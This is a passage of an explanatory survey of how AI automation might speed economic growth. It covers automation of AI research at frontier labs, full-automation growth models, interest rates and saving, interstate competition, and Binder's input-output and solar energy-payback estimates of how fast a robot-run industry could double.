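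A fixed supply of chips could also limit the usefulness of new algorithms. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms in recent years improved about 2.5-fold a year for large models and 1.5-fold a year for small ones, so some new methods may help only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large models because they expected their models to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for other methods.

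Time and data set further limits. The longest training runs take three months or more, although developers can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues also report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own training data and check the answers. Biology gives slower and more expensive feedback, so progress in biology might not keep up with rapid progress in AI research.

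Cunningham and colleagues note that an AI system could become much better at improving algorithms, and so at improving itself, without becoming much better at most other work. AI research would then accelerate, but world output would not grow faster. The improvements could still spread to other work if, for instance, the system discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples.

### How far AI companies have automated their research

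Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision, and put the March share at 1%. Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how automated each was. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the total.

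The figure is higher than all three of Davidson and colleagues' thresholds, but it covers AI research at only one company. Even full automation of software research only reaches the borderline by itself. If the whole industry had automated 26% of its software research, about 15% of hardware research would still have to be automated to meet the condition for software and hardware together. The share of tasks automated is also a poor measure of how much faster research is going. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

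Google DeepMind found even less acceleration. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. However, in an interview published on 29 November, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help just offset the growing difficulty of research,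 in which case progress would have slowed without it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far the industry is from a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. They take r to be about one, so for progress to sustain itself, a gain of 6.5 points would have to make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026, so research would have had to become about 12 times as productive to reach that threshold. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably an overestimate. However, the benefit per point seems to be rising,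 so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In tests, AI models have done better at choosing the next step in a research project than at inventing a new method. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Its choice was at least as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to find a training technique as useful as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, even though the models could spend thousands of dollars on computing.

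The tasks that AI can finish are quickly getting longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation organisation METR that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Tadepalli assumed a doubling every 4.3 months. The faster rate would raise the score for the range of tasks from 3.45 to about 4.1, but the score for efficiency, which is the tighter limit, would stay at 1.07.

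Scientists outside AI research use AI a great deal, but it helps them less in the laboratory, according to a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. In Davidson and colleagues' model, research in general has by far the highest β, so the same amount of automation would advance it much less than it would advance AI software.

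## Machines that replace workers and build more machines

Besides speeding up invention, AI could raise growth by removing the limit set by the number of workers. If machines did all the work people do, growth could speed up even if technology stood still.

The production function Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.6 × N^0.1 shows how that limit works when technology, labour and land are fixed. Suppose the economy owns capital worth three years of its output, reinvests 25% of output each year and loses 5% of its capital to wear. At first, investment is 25% of a year's output and wear is 15%, so the capital stock grows. But each extra machine adds less output than the one before and wears out just as fast. Growth stops when capital reaches five years' output, because replacing worn-out machines then takes all the investment. By that point output has risen by only 24%. If the economy reinvested 80% of its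 output, it would roughly double in size before growth stopped. Even if it reinvested everything, it would reach only about 2.25 times its starting size.

This formula is generous because it sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at one, and Trammell and Korinek conclude from the evidence that the true figure today is no higher. If it is below one, Trammell explains, adding capital alone cannot raise output above a fixed ceiling. Rich countries have avoided the ceiling by making each worker about 2% more productive every year. Capital accumulates as output grows but labour does not, so the most profitable inventions have tended to be those that make scarce workers more productive.

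### Growth when machines do the work

Trammell and Korinek, whose review appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, begin with the simplest case of full automation, in which machines can replace workers perfectly:

Y = AK + BL

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of capital (no longer technology in general), and B is the yearly output of one worker. Each additional machine adds A to yearly output, no matter how many already exist. If one unit of output can be turned into one unit of capital, A is also the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

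Capital grows by the share s of output that the economy reinvests, minus the fraction d that wears out:

dK/dt = s(AK + BL) − dK

Dividing by K gives a growth rate of sA + sBL/K − d. The middle term is the contribution of human workers. It shrinks towards zero as machines multiply, which leaves

g = sA − d

If A, the output per unit of capital, stays the same, capital and output grow exponentially without technical progress. If the capital stock equals three years' output, A is 1/3. At 5% depreciation, reinvesting 25% of output then gives growth of about 3%, roughly the present rate, and reinvesting 80% gives about 22%. Even if owners reinvested everything, output would take 2.4 years to double, so full automation doesn't guarantee that output doubles every year.

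| Capital stock | A | Growth if owners reinvest 25% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years' output | 0.33 | 3.3% (doubles in 21 years) | 11.7% (5.9 years) | 21.7% (3.2 years) |
| 1 year's output | 1 | 20% (3.5 years) | 45% (18 months) | 75% (11 months) |
| 6 months' output | 2 | 45% (18 months) | 95% (9 months) | 155% (5 months) |

If A rises, growth is superexponential. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. In a slower example, owners reinvest half of output, and A starts at 1/3 and doubles every ten years. Growth is then 12% at the start, 28% after ten years and 62% after twenty. Inventors would have good reason to raise A, because once labour is no longer scarce, the most valuable inventions are those that make capital more productive. If A rises at a steady percentage rate, growth keeps getting faster,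 but output never becomes infinite at a definite date. For that to happen, the percentage rate at which A rises must also keep increasing, as it might if machines also did the research. This holds only while land and energy are plentiful enough not to pull A down.

Machines might also become able to build more machines before they can make everything that people consume. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which robots build more robots without human help, but consumer goods still need human labour and their output depends on capital raised to the power 0.3. Consumption then grows 0.3 times as fast as capital, so if the number of machines doubled every year, consumption would grow by about 21% a year. If labour is harder to replace than that formula implies, consumption can grow only as fast as workers become more productive, however many machines there are.

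### What a machine worker costs

Capital is worth about three years' output in an economy where workers are scarce. After full automation the ratio could be very different, depending mainly on the cost of a machine that does one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, model an economy that can invest either in ordinary capital or in AI workers. Using a US capital stock of $70 trillion and a workforce of 165 million, they find that output grows by more than 30% a year, with no technical progress, if

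c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does as much work as one person. They estimate c at about $15,000, by pricing enough computing hardware to match a common estimate of the brain's computing speed. Reinvesting 20% of output is then enough for 30% growth, and Western countries have often saved that much.

Growth of 30% from 20% saving implies an A of about 1.5. If an AI worker costs $150,000 instead, A falls to about 0.3 by the same formula, close to the 1/3 in the first row of the table, and 30% growth would require reinvesting all output. The growth estimate therefore depends heavily on the $15,000 figure, which looks too low for the economy as a whole. It covers computing and electricity but not the robot bodies needed for physical work, and estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by several orders of magnitude. The formula also assumes that machines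 wear out at a rate far below 30% a year, which may not be true of chips. Slow construction matters less, since Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investment and use reduce growth only slightly.

Robots can be worth buying long before they are cheap enough to cause fast growth. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages eventually make robots profitable even if the robots never improve. In their model, with a capital exponent of 0.3, a robot pays for itself if it costs less than 2.3 times the average capital per worker. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, that average is about $420,000, so a robot that could replace a person completely would be profitable at nearly $1 million, provided it lasted as long as other equipment and cost nothing to run. But at that price, A would be only about 0.1. With 5% depreciation, robots reproducing themselves could add at most 5% a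 year to output, even if owners reinvested everything.

### Hanson's model

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson describes how machines might at first help workers and later replace them. In his model, output depends on many jobs, and doing any one of them better makes the rest more valuable. While computers are expensive, they take only the few jobs at which they have the greatest advantage, which makes people in the other jobs more valuable. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, until they do most of them.

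Computers could replace workers quickly. In one example, people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years.

To calculate growth, Hanson assumes that the population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1%. Halving every two years means that computer prices fall at a continuous rate of about 35% a year. The exponents in the production function are 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for all other capital. Before machines replace workers, growth is

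(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

and output doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, computers take over labour's exponent as well as their own, and growth becomes

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

so that output doubles every 18 months. If people keep some of the work, perhaps because customers like being served by a human, and labour's exponent falls only to 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

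The acceleration comes almost entirely from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling, the second formula would give 1%/0.23, or 4.3%, the same rate as before machines replaced workers. In Y = AK + BL, by contrast, machines sustain growth even at constant prices. The models differ because Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 71% instead of 100%. He chose these diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative.

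Small changes to this assumption have large effects. Raising all three exponents by 20% brings their sum to 0.92 and cuts the new doubling time from 18 months to less than six. In another version of the model, where technology improves with production experience, reducing labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and reducing it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without limit. Nobody knows the returns to scale of a fully automated economy to within a few percentage points, so the model is stronger evidence for much faster growth than for any particular rate.

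Hanson also assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines start work immediately, which makes growth too fast. But the main version of his model makes growth too slow by assuming that faster economic growth does nothing to speed up technology. To support such high growth rates, he cited his earlier projection from historical growth. Its median date for a shift to doubling every one to two years was around 2025, but world output grew by only 3.5% that year.

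### Interest rates and the reward for saving

The share of output that owners reinvest depends partly on the return they earn. With A at 1/3 and 5% depreciation, a machine worth $100 produces about $33 of output a year and loses $5 of its value, so its owner earns about 28%. If the interest rate were lower than that, people would borrow to buy more machines, and competition for loans would push the rate up to about 28%. If A were 1, the rate would be 95%.

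Interest rates that high would change which projects were worth funding. At 5%, a payment of $100 due in ten years is worth $61 today, and at 28% it is worth $6. Investors would be reluctant to fund a dam or a railway that took decades to pay for itself, but they might still fund a factory that did so in three years.

Economists relate saving to the interest rate with the formula

g = (r − ρ)/η

where g is the growth of consumption, r the interest rate and ρ (rho) people's impatience, the rate at which they discount the future. η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, uses 3% for impatience and 1 for η, so consumption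 growth of 2% per person goes with a return of 5%.

At an interest rate of 28%, the same values give growth of 25%, which would require owners to reinvest 91% of output. With η at 2, they would reinvest 53% and growth would be about 13%. People with a high η save less because they expect to be rich later and would rather consume more now. For output to double every year, g has to be 69%, so the interest rate would have to be 72% if η is 1 and 141% if η is 2. With 5% depreciation, the capital stock could then be worth no more than about 16 months' output if η is 1 and eight months' if η is 2.

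The formula treats the owners of capital as a single family that plans indefinitely far ahead. In practice, saving depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital save more than people who live off wages, so automation might raise saving. But they also cite models in which retired people own most of the capital and want to spend it soon.

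Investors may also not keep everything their projects earn, because competitors copy successful products and governments tax profits. If copying and taxes took half of the 28% return, the formula would give growth of 11% instead of 25%, with η still at 1.

Hanson's 1998 essay uses this reasoning to explain why new technologies rarely speed up the whole economy. The interest rate matches the return on the least profitable project that investors still fund, so an invention that makes only some projects more profitable has little effect on the rate. Even free electricity would change little at first, because consumers pay mostly for distribution rather than generation. Hanson doubted that any single technology could be useful enough across the economy to cause very fast growth, but thought that accumulated progress might do so in about 150 years. Machines able to do any job at a competitive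 cost come closer to being that widely useful than electricity or computers did, because nearly every project needs labour.

### Who would want so much output

If machines keep getting more productive, a high but constant η does not stop growth from accelerating. With η at 10, consumption grows at only a tenth of the gap between the interest rate and impatience, but its growth rate still rises as the interest rate rises. Trammell and Korinek show that saving falls fast enough to prevent the acceleration only if η rises without limit as people get richer, which means that further increases in consumption become almost worthless to them.

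Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* works through an extreme version of this case. On an island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment that belongs to 10 owners. Each owner consumes 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so output collapses.

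Imas then gives a numerical example of a less extreme case. Before automation, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents, so the average is 62 cents. People also buy 38 units of goods whatever their income, so total output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. Automation cuts the workers' share to 5%, which reduces the average to 23.5 cents. Goods also get 30% cheaper, but people already have nearly enough of them, so the fixed part of consumption rises only from 38 to 40. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or 52.

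This calculation leaves out investment. When Imas includes it, keeping output at 100 requires investment to rise from 15% of output to over 50%. Normally, interest rates would fall until firms borrowed and invested everything that owners saved. If rates cannot fall far enough, output drops to about 37. Imas considers investment of more than 50% of output unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear, but rapid growth through self-reproducing machines requires investment on about that scale. The disagreement is over whether building more machines would stay profitable. Interest rates would rise towards the return on machines if it did, but would fall as far as they could if owners ran out of uses for the output.

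Imas concludes that output probably would not shrink. Automation is likely to be gradual, and governments could give everyone a share of the income from capital, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does on a small scale. People also keep finding new things to want. Lighting has become about 40,000 times cheaper since 1800, and although people don't want 40,000 times as much of it, they now pay for air conditioning, foreign travel and video games. Imas suggests that rich owners might spend their money on AI companions or longer lives. Trammell notes that anyone can now have unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so readers spend their money on new books.

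Too little saving could also hold back growth. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages, leaving young people with less to save. The capital stock then shrinks, and later generations are poorer even though technology has improved.

### Investment, rivalry and very large projects

Much of the world still has far too little. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, argue that cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the material comfort that only the very richest have today. Meeting those needs would take a great deal of production, but this would happen only if poor people owned some of the machines or received some of the income. An economy that doubled every year might then meet those needs within a decade.

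Beyond that point, a small number of owners with open-ended aims could keep growth going. Suppose 99% of capital belongs to people who have all they want and only replace what wears out. The other 1% belongs to people who earn 28% a year and reinvest all of it, perhaps because they want to settle other planets or build enormous computers. After 16 years, the second group owns half of all capital, and the total capital stock is growing by 14% a year. Satiation would therefore stop growth only if nearly all owners were satisfied or governments restrained the rest. The ambitious owners would also need land and energy, which the others might refuse to sell.

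States have reasons to expand production even if their citizens don't want to consume more. Davidson and Hadshar expect rival states to compete to develop the military technology that cheap physical labour would make possible. If two countries start out equal and A is 1, a country that reinvests 80% of its output grows 30 percentage points faster than one that reinvests 50%. The faster-growing country is twice as large as the other after 2.3 years and 99 times as large after 15. If A is 1/3, reaching the same leads takes 7 and 46 years. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson 2025) considers how the leading country in AI might come to control more than 99% of world output by growing faster than the others, at a rate that also rises over time.

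A much smaller lead might still matter. Forethought's interview *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, and so bring military dominance. The comparison is loose, since twice as many factories do not automatically produce better weapons. A smaller country with nuclear weapons could also still deter a larger one.

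In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder argues that competition makes it hard for any country to choose slow growth. A country that prefers to consume its output risks falling behind one that reinvests it, so each has a reason to build more than its people want. An agreement to limit expansion could remove that pressure, but it would have to cover every country able to build self-reproducing industry. With A at 1, a country that broke the agreement could double its output in under a year, leaving the others little time to respond.

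## How fast a fully automated industry could double

How fast machines could multiply depends on A, the yearly output per unit of capital. The values of A used so far came from economy-wide totals, which lump together houses, offices, steel mills and robots. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts instead from what each industry buys from the others and what equipment it owns. This gives the fastest growth that a given set of production methods would allow. It isn't a forecast, because it doesn't predict when machines will be able to do all the work or whether people will let them build such an economy.

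Binder's method is *input-output analysis*, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. An input-output table has a row for every product and a column for every industry. The column for aircraft makers, for instance, shows how much aluminium they buy.

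### A two-industry example

Suppose a fully automated economy consists only of steel mills and machine factories. Its sales in one year, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

| Product | Sold to steel mills | Sold to machine factories | Available for investment | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Machines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The mills have $75 billion of machines and the factories have $50 billion, for a total of $125 billion. If 10% of machines wear out each year, $12.5 billion of the new ones are replacements and the other $87.5 billion add to the stock. The stock therefore grows by 87.5/125, or 70%, a year and doubles in about a year.

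This works only if the two industries grow together, with $2 of machines for every $1 of steel. Otherwise, either the mills would be too small to supply the factories, or they would be too large and some steel would be useless until the factories caught up. The *Von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand when it reinvests everything it produces. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute it and the mix of industries it requires.

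For any number of industries, the calculation is

x = Mx + Dx + gKx

where x lists the output of each industry and g is the growth rate. The table M gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of its output, D the equipment it has to replace, and K the equipment it needs in the first place. All output goes to one of these three uses, so nothing is left for consumption. A computer can solve the equation for g and for the mix of industries at the same time.

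### Binder's estimate from US data

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion* applies this equation to 398 US industries, using government tables for 2017. Other official data show how much equipment and how many buildings industries own, in about 60 categories, and how fast each category wears out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry relies on, which raises the total capital stock from $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The capital data cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, so he has to assume that every industry in a group needs the same amount of capital per dollar of output.

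Growth also depends on how many hours a week the machines run, since a factory that runs twice as long can make twice as much with the same equipment. Binder takes current and maximum operating hours for manufacturers from a Census Bureau survey and uses other sources for mining, utilities and construction. The table gives continuous annual growth rates, without accounting for construction delays or consumption.

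| How much plants run | Robots and computing free | Central costs | Tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 61% | 56% | 33% |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 77% | 72% | 42% |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 85% | 79% | 46% |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 138% | 126% | 69% |

Most of Binder's further tests start from the central estimate for plants that run around the clock with normal downtime. The exact figure is 0.788 a year, so output doubles in under 11 months. He expects a real robot economy to do somewhat better, because robots could maintain equipment faster than people can. But machines would still have to cool down and tools would still wear out, so no economy could reach the figures in the last row.

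The central estimate assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. A robot that works nearly all the time replaces about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Full-size humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Binder expects mass production to make them much cheaper, because their parts resemble those of a car. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

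The robots' AI runs in data centres. An eight-chip server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. Binder uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which implies that one server can replace about 130 workers. For each dollar of yearly wages that machines replace, industry then needs about 5 cents of computing capital, plus 10 cents of robots if the work is physical. These additions reduce growth only slightly, from 85% to 79%, because most of the capital in an industrial economy is other machines and buildings.

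Higher costs would slow growth more than Binder suggests. In his own table, a tenfold increase cuts growth from 79% to 46% and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18, though he writes in his shorter article that even an increase of that size would not affect growth significantly. At ten times the central estimate, a robot would cost $300,000, roughly the price of today's models. Carlsmith's range for the computing needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing as the central estimate, a server would replace one or two people instead of 130, and computing would become one of the main things an automated economy had to build. However, computing costs have been falling quickly, and Binder's calculation assumes that they stop falling.

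### Construction delays and consumption

A machine cannot help build other machines until it is delivered and installed. In the two-industry economy, a six-month delay between making a machine and using it would reduce growth from 70% to 52% a year, and a one-year delay would reduce it to 42%. Delays reduce growth more when growth is fast, because the economy has to set aside capital for a much larger future economy.

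*The AI industrial explosion* tests different delays for equipment and for buildings. If equipment takes about five weeks to put into service and buildings take three months, growth falls from 79% to 70%. A one-year delay for buildings reduces it to 59%, and a two-year delay to 48%. These delays are averages over all the materials in a building. Since the last materials arrive shortly before a factory opens, the average delay is about half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

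The next table combines these adjustments. It includes an allowance for poorer ores and for replacing fossil fuels, and assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

| Adjustments, each added to the ones above | Around the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free robots and computing | 85% | 138% |
| Cost of robots and computing | 79% | 126% |
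| More expensive mining and energy | 70% | 120% |
| Construction delays | 59% | 95% |
| Some output consumed | 32% | 57% |

Output doubles in 9 to 14 months before consumption, and in roughly 15 to 26 months with it. The last row uses Hanson's kind of savings formula, so it depends on how much the machines' owners want to consume. All these rates would count as explosive growth if GDP rose as fast as physical output.

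### Why economy-wide figures suggest slower growth

If capital is worth three years' output and depreciates by 5% a year, the formula g = sA − d gives growth of at most 28% a year, even if owners reinvest everything. Binder's figure is 56% for plants running at their present hours.

The main reason is that much of today's capital isn't used to produce more capital. Suppose the two-industry economy also has $250 billion of houses, which provide $25 billion of shelter a year. Final output is $125 billion a year (machines plus shelter), and total capital is $375 billion, or three years' output. From those totals, A looks like 1/3, which would limit growth to 23% a year after 10% depreciation. But the mills and factories can still expand by 70% a year, because they don't need more houses to expand.

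Binder's fastest-growing economy has a very different mix of industries from today's. Machinery rises from 1.1% of US output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. Shops, hospitals and restaurants almost disappear from the calculation. The US economy would need several years to change its mix this much, so it could not start growing at Binder's rates as soon as full automation became possible.

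The rest of the difference comes from longer operating hours, which raise growth from 56% to 79%. At that rate, with 5% depreciation, the industrial economy's capital would be worth only about 14 months of output instead of three years.

The actual economy grows even more slowly than its capital would permit. Binder points out that there are no spare workers to staff extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most investment only replaces worn-out capital.

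Binder repeated the calculation for other rich countries, using less detailed data and assuming free labour and present operating hours. The rates ranged from 39% in Germany to 68% in France, excluding the United Kingdom and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable. This is a useful check on the data and shows that the results are not unique to the United States, but all the estimates assume that machines can do every necessary job.

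Binder makes his claims conditional on that assumption. Someone who reposted Forethought's interview with him on an online forum commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood", which is a fair description. The tables of purchases from 2017 are good evidence that machines and factories could produce more of themselves quickly if workers were cheap and unlimited, but they can't show whether AI can supply those workers.

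### Production methods suited to cheap machine labour

Factories in 2017 used methods that made sense when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. Binder estimates that after full automation, robots and computing could do a worker's job for roughly 8% of the present wage. Machines and buildings would be relatively scarce, since existing ones could be used to make more. Using more labour and less capital would then be more profitable.

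Binder finds that the Von Neumann growth rate of the US economy, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with expensive equipment. For a robot economy, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

He tests several changes that require no new technology. The starting rate is 68% a year, with plants running around the clock and construction as fast as on the best current projects.

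- Removing offices, payroll departments, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need raises growth to 88%.
- Managing all plants more like the best ones, building cheaper machines that wear out sooner and using more robots in place of other equipment raises it to 128%.
- Choosing the cheapest production methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017, in addition to most of these changes, raises it to between 169% and 184%.

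The faster the economy grows, the stronger the case for cheaper, shorter-lived machines. If output doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years will still be working when the economy is about a billion times larger. Its output will hardly matter by then, so it makes more sense to build a cheaper machine that wears out sooner and spend the savings on more machines.

Binder's central range is 100% to 200% a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about the removal of offices and similar overheads. For replacing machinery with robots, he takes estimates from studies of small wage changes and applies them to a fall of more than 90%. Historical methods are also hard to compare because many products have changed. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to include, and for some of those he has to use inflation-adjusted sales instead of physical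 quantities.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* estimates a similar starting speed using a less detailed method, then considers how growth might accelerate. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The note describes three stages: people working under the direction of AI, factories run by robots, and nanotechnology.

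AI might be able to plan and supervise physical work before robots can do it. Workers could wear cameras and microphones and receive instructions as they worked, while AI reorganised whole factories and coordinated large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains:

- Individual workers become about twice as productive. The best workers in a firm currently produce about 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
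- Organisations become about three times as productive, which would bring them up to the level of today's top firms.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. This is a one-time increase with no doubling time, because people can only work so efficiently. It is also probably too high if the supply of machines stays the same. In the production function from the first section, where labour has an exponent of 0.6, four times as much effective labour raises output only 2.3-fold. If organisations also became three times as productive, the total gain would be about sevenfold. The estimate is also based on differences among existing workers and firms, some of which may come from better equipment or locations that AI instructions could not reproduce.

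In the second stage, robots take over physical work and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively put the initial doubling time at about a year with current physical technology, though their appendix also gives it as "on the order of a few years". The number of industrial robots worldwide most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods of doubling about every two years. Those products had customers and human workers, so their growth is evidence that production can expand quickly, but not that machines could expand it by themselves.

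If robots became easier to make, growth would accelerate. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar collect such estimates for chemicals, energy, electronics and other fields, and conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before robots became half as expensive and grew twice as fast. With the middle value of three, and a first doubling time of one year, the sequence would be:

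| Number of robots (start = 1) | Time since start | Doubling time from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 months |
| 8 | 3 years | 6 months |
| 64 | 4.5 years | 3 months |
| 512 | 5.25 years | 6 weeks |

This growth is superexponential, and it leads to absurd results if nothing stops it. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion robots if each used as much energy as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. The doubling time by then would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fell. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the rule that produces these figures must stop applying before growth gets that fast. They add that robots need factories and infrastructure, and whichever of these improved most slowly could hold back the rest.

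The third stage would begin when machines of ordinary size could not work any faster. Small machines can generally copy themselves more quickly than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their mass and can take in materials faster. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that industry would therefore keep shrinking its machines, eventually to the atomic scale. They expect doubling times of days or weeks to be possible in this stage, but they base this on living things, since nobody has built a nanoscale machine able to reproduce an industrial economy.

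### Energy payback as a speed limit

Binder looks for a limit on advanced industry in the energy that it takes to build an energy system. The *energy payback time*, T, is the time such a system needs to produce the energy that was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, T is ten days. Even if it used all its energy to make copies of itself, and everything else were free, it could not grow faster than

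g = 1/T

At a payback time of ten days, the energy system therefore needs at least 6.9 days to double.

Growth would be much slower if an automated economy ran on utility-scale solar panels made with present methods. Binder calculates a payback time of about 1.6 years for these panels, which would limit growth to 64% a year. The whole economy would grow even more slowly, at about 48% a year, because it also needs other capital.

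Most of the material in a modern solar panel helps it survive outdoors for decades. A rapidly growing economy would have little use for panels that lasted so long, so Binder designs a system to last one year. The panel is a thin plastic film that machines roll out across the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams.

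Making that square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules. At a sunny site it delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, or about 3.5 megajoules a day, so the film generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours. Generating the energy used to make the rest of the system takes longer. If the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres and some of it has to be stored for the night, the times add up as follows.

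| Part of the system | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Panels, including extra ones to cover losses | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 6.6 days |
| Iron-air batteries | 2.0 days |
| Total | 10.4 days |

Those figures leave out the factories that make the panels and cables. An aluminium smelter, for example, takes about 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it. This would hardly matter if the smelter ran for decades. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, however, most smelters are very new and have made little aluminium, so each tonne has to carry a larger share of the energy used to build them. Binder estimates that, for a growth rate of g per day, the factories add 154g days to the payback time. The growth limit then becomes

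g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 5.4% a day. At that rate, the factories add 8.3 days to the payback time, and the energy system doubles in 13 days. When Binder also allows for the time needed to process materials and build the factories, the doubling time rises to 16 days. The doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month across four versions of the system, with and without storage or long transmission lines, and with up to 12 days of delay at each link in the supply chain.

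Nobody has built any version of this system. Perovskite panels with two absorbing layers are not yet in large-scale production, and the catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Binder used AI models to help design the panels and estimate the size of the factories. Most of those factories are between one and six times lighter, for the energy they handle, than comparable industries today, but the estimate for trucks and other transport is 19 times lower. The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain. It is easier to believe the more general conclusion that solar power could take days or weeks, instead of a year or more, to generate the energy used to build it, because this comes mainly from using much less material.

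### Chips, complex machinery and living things

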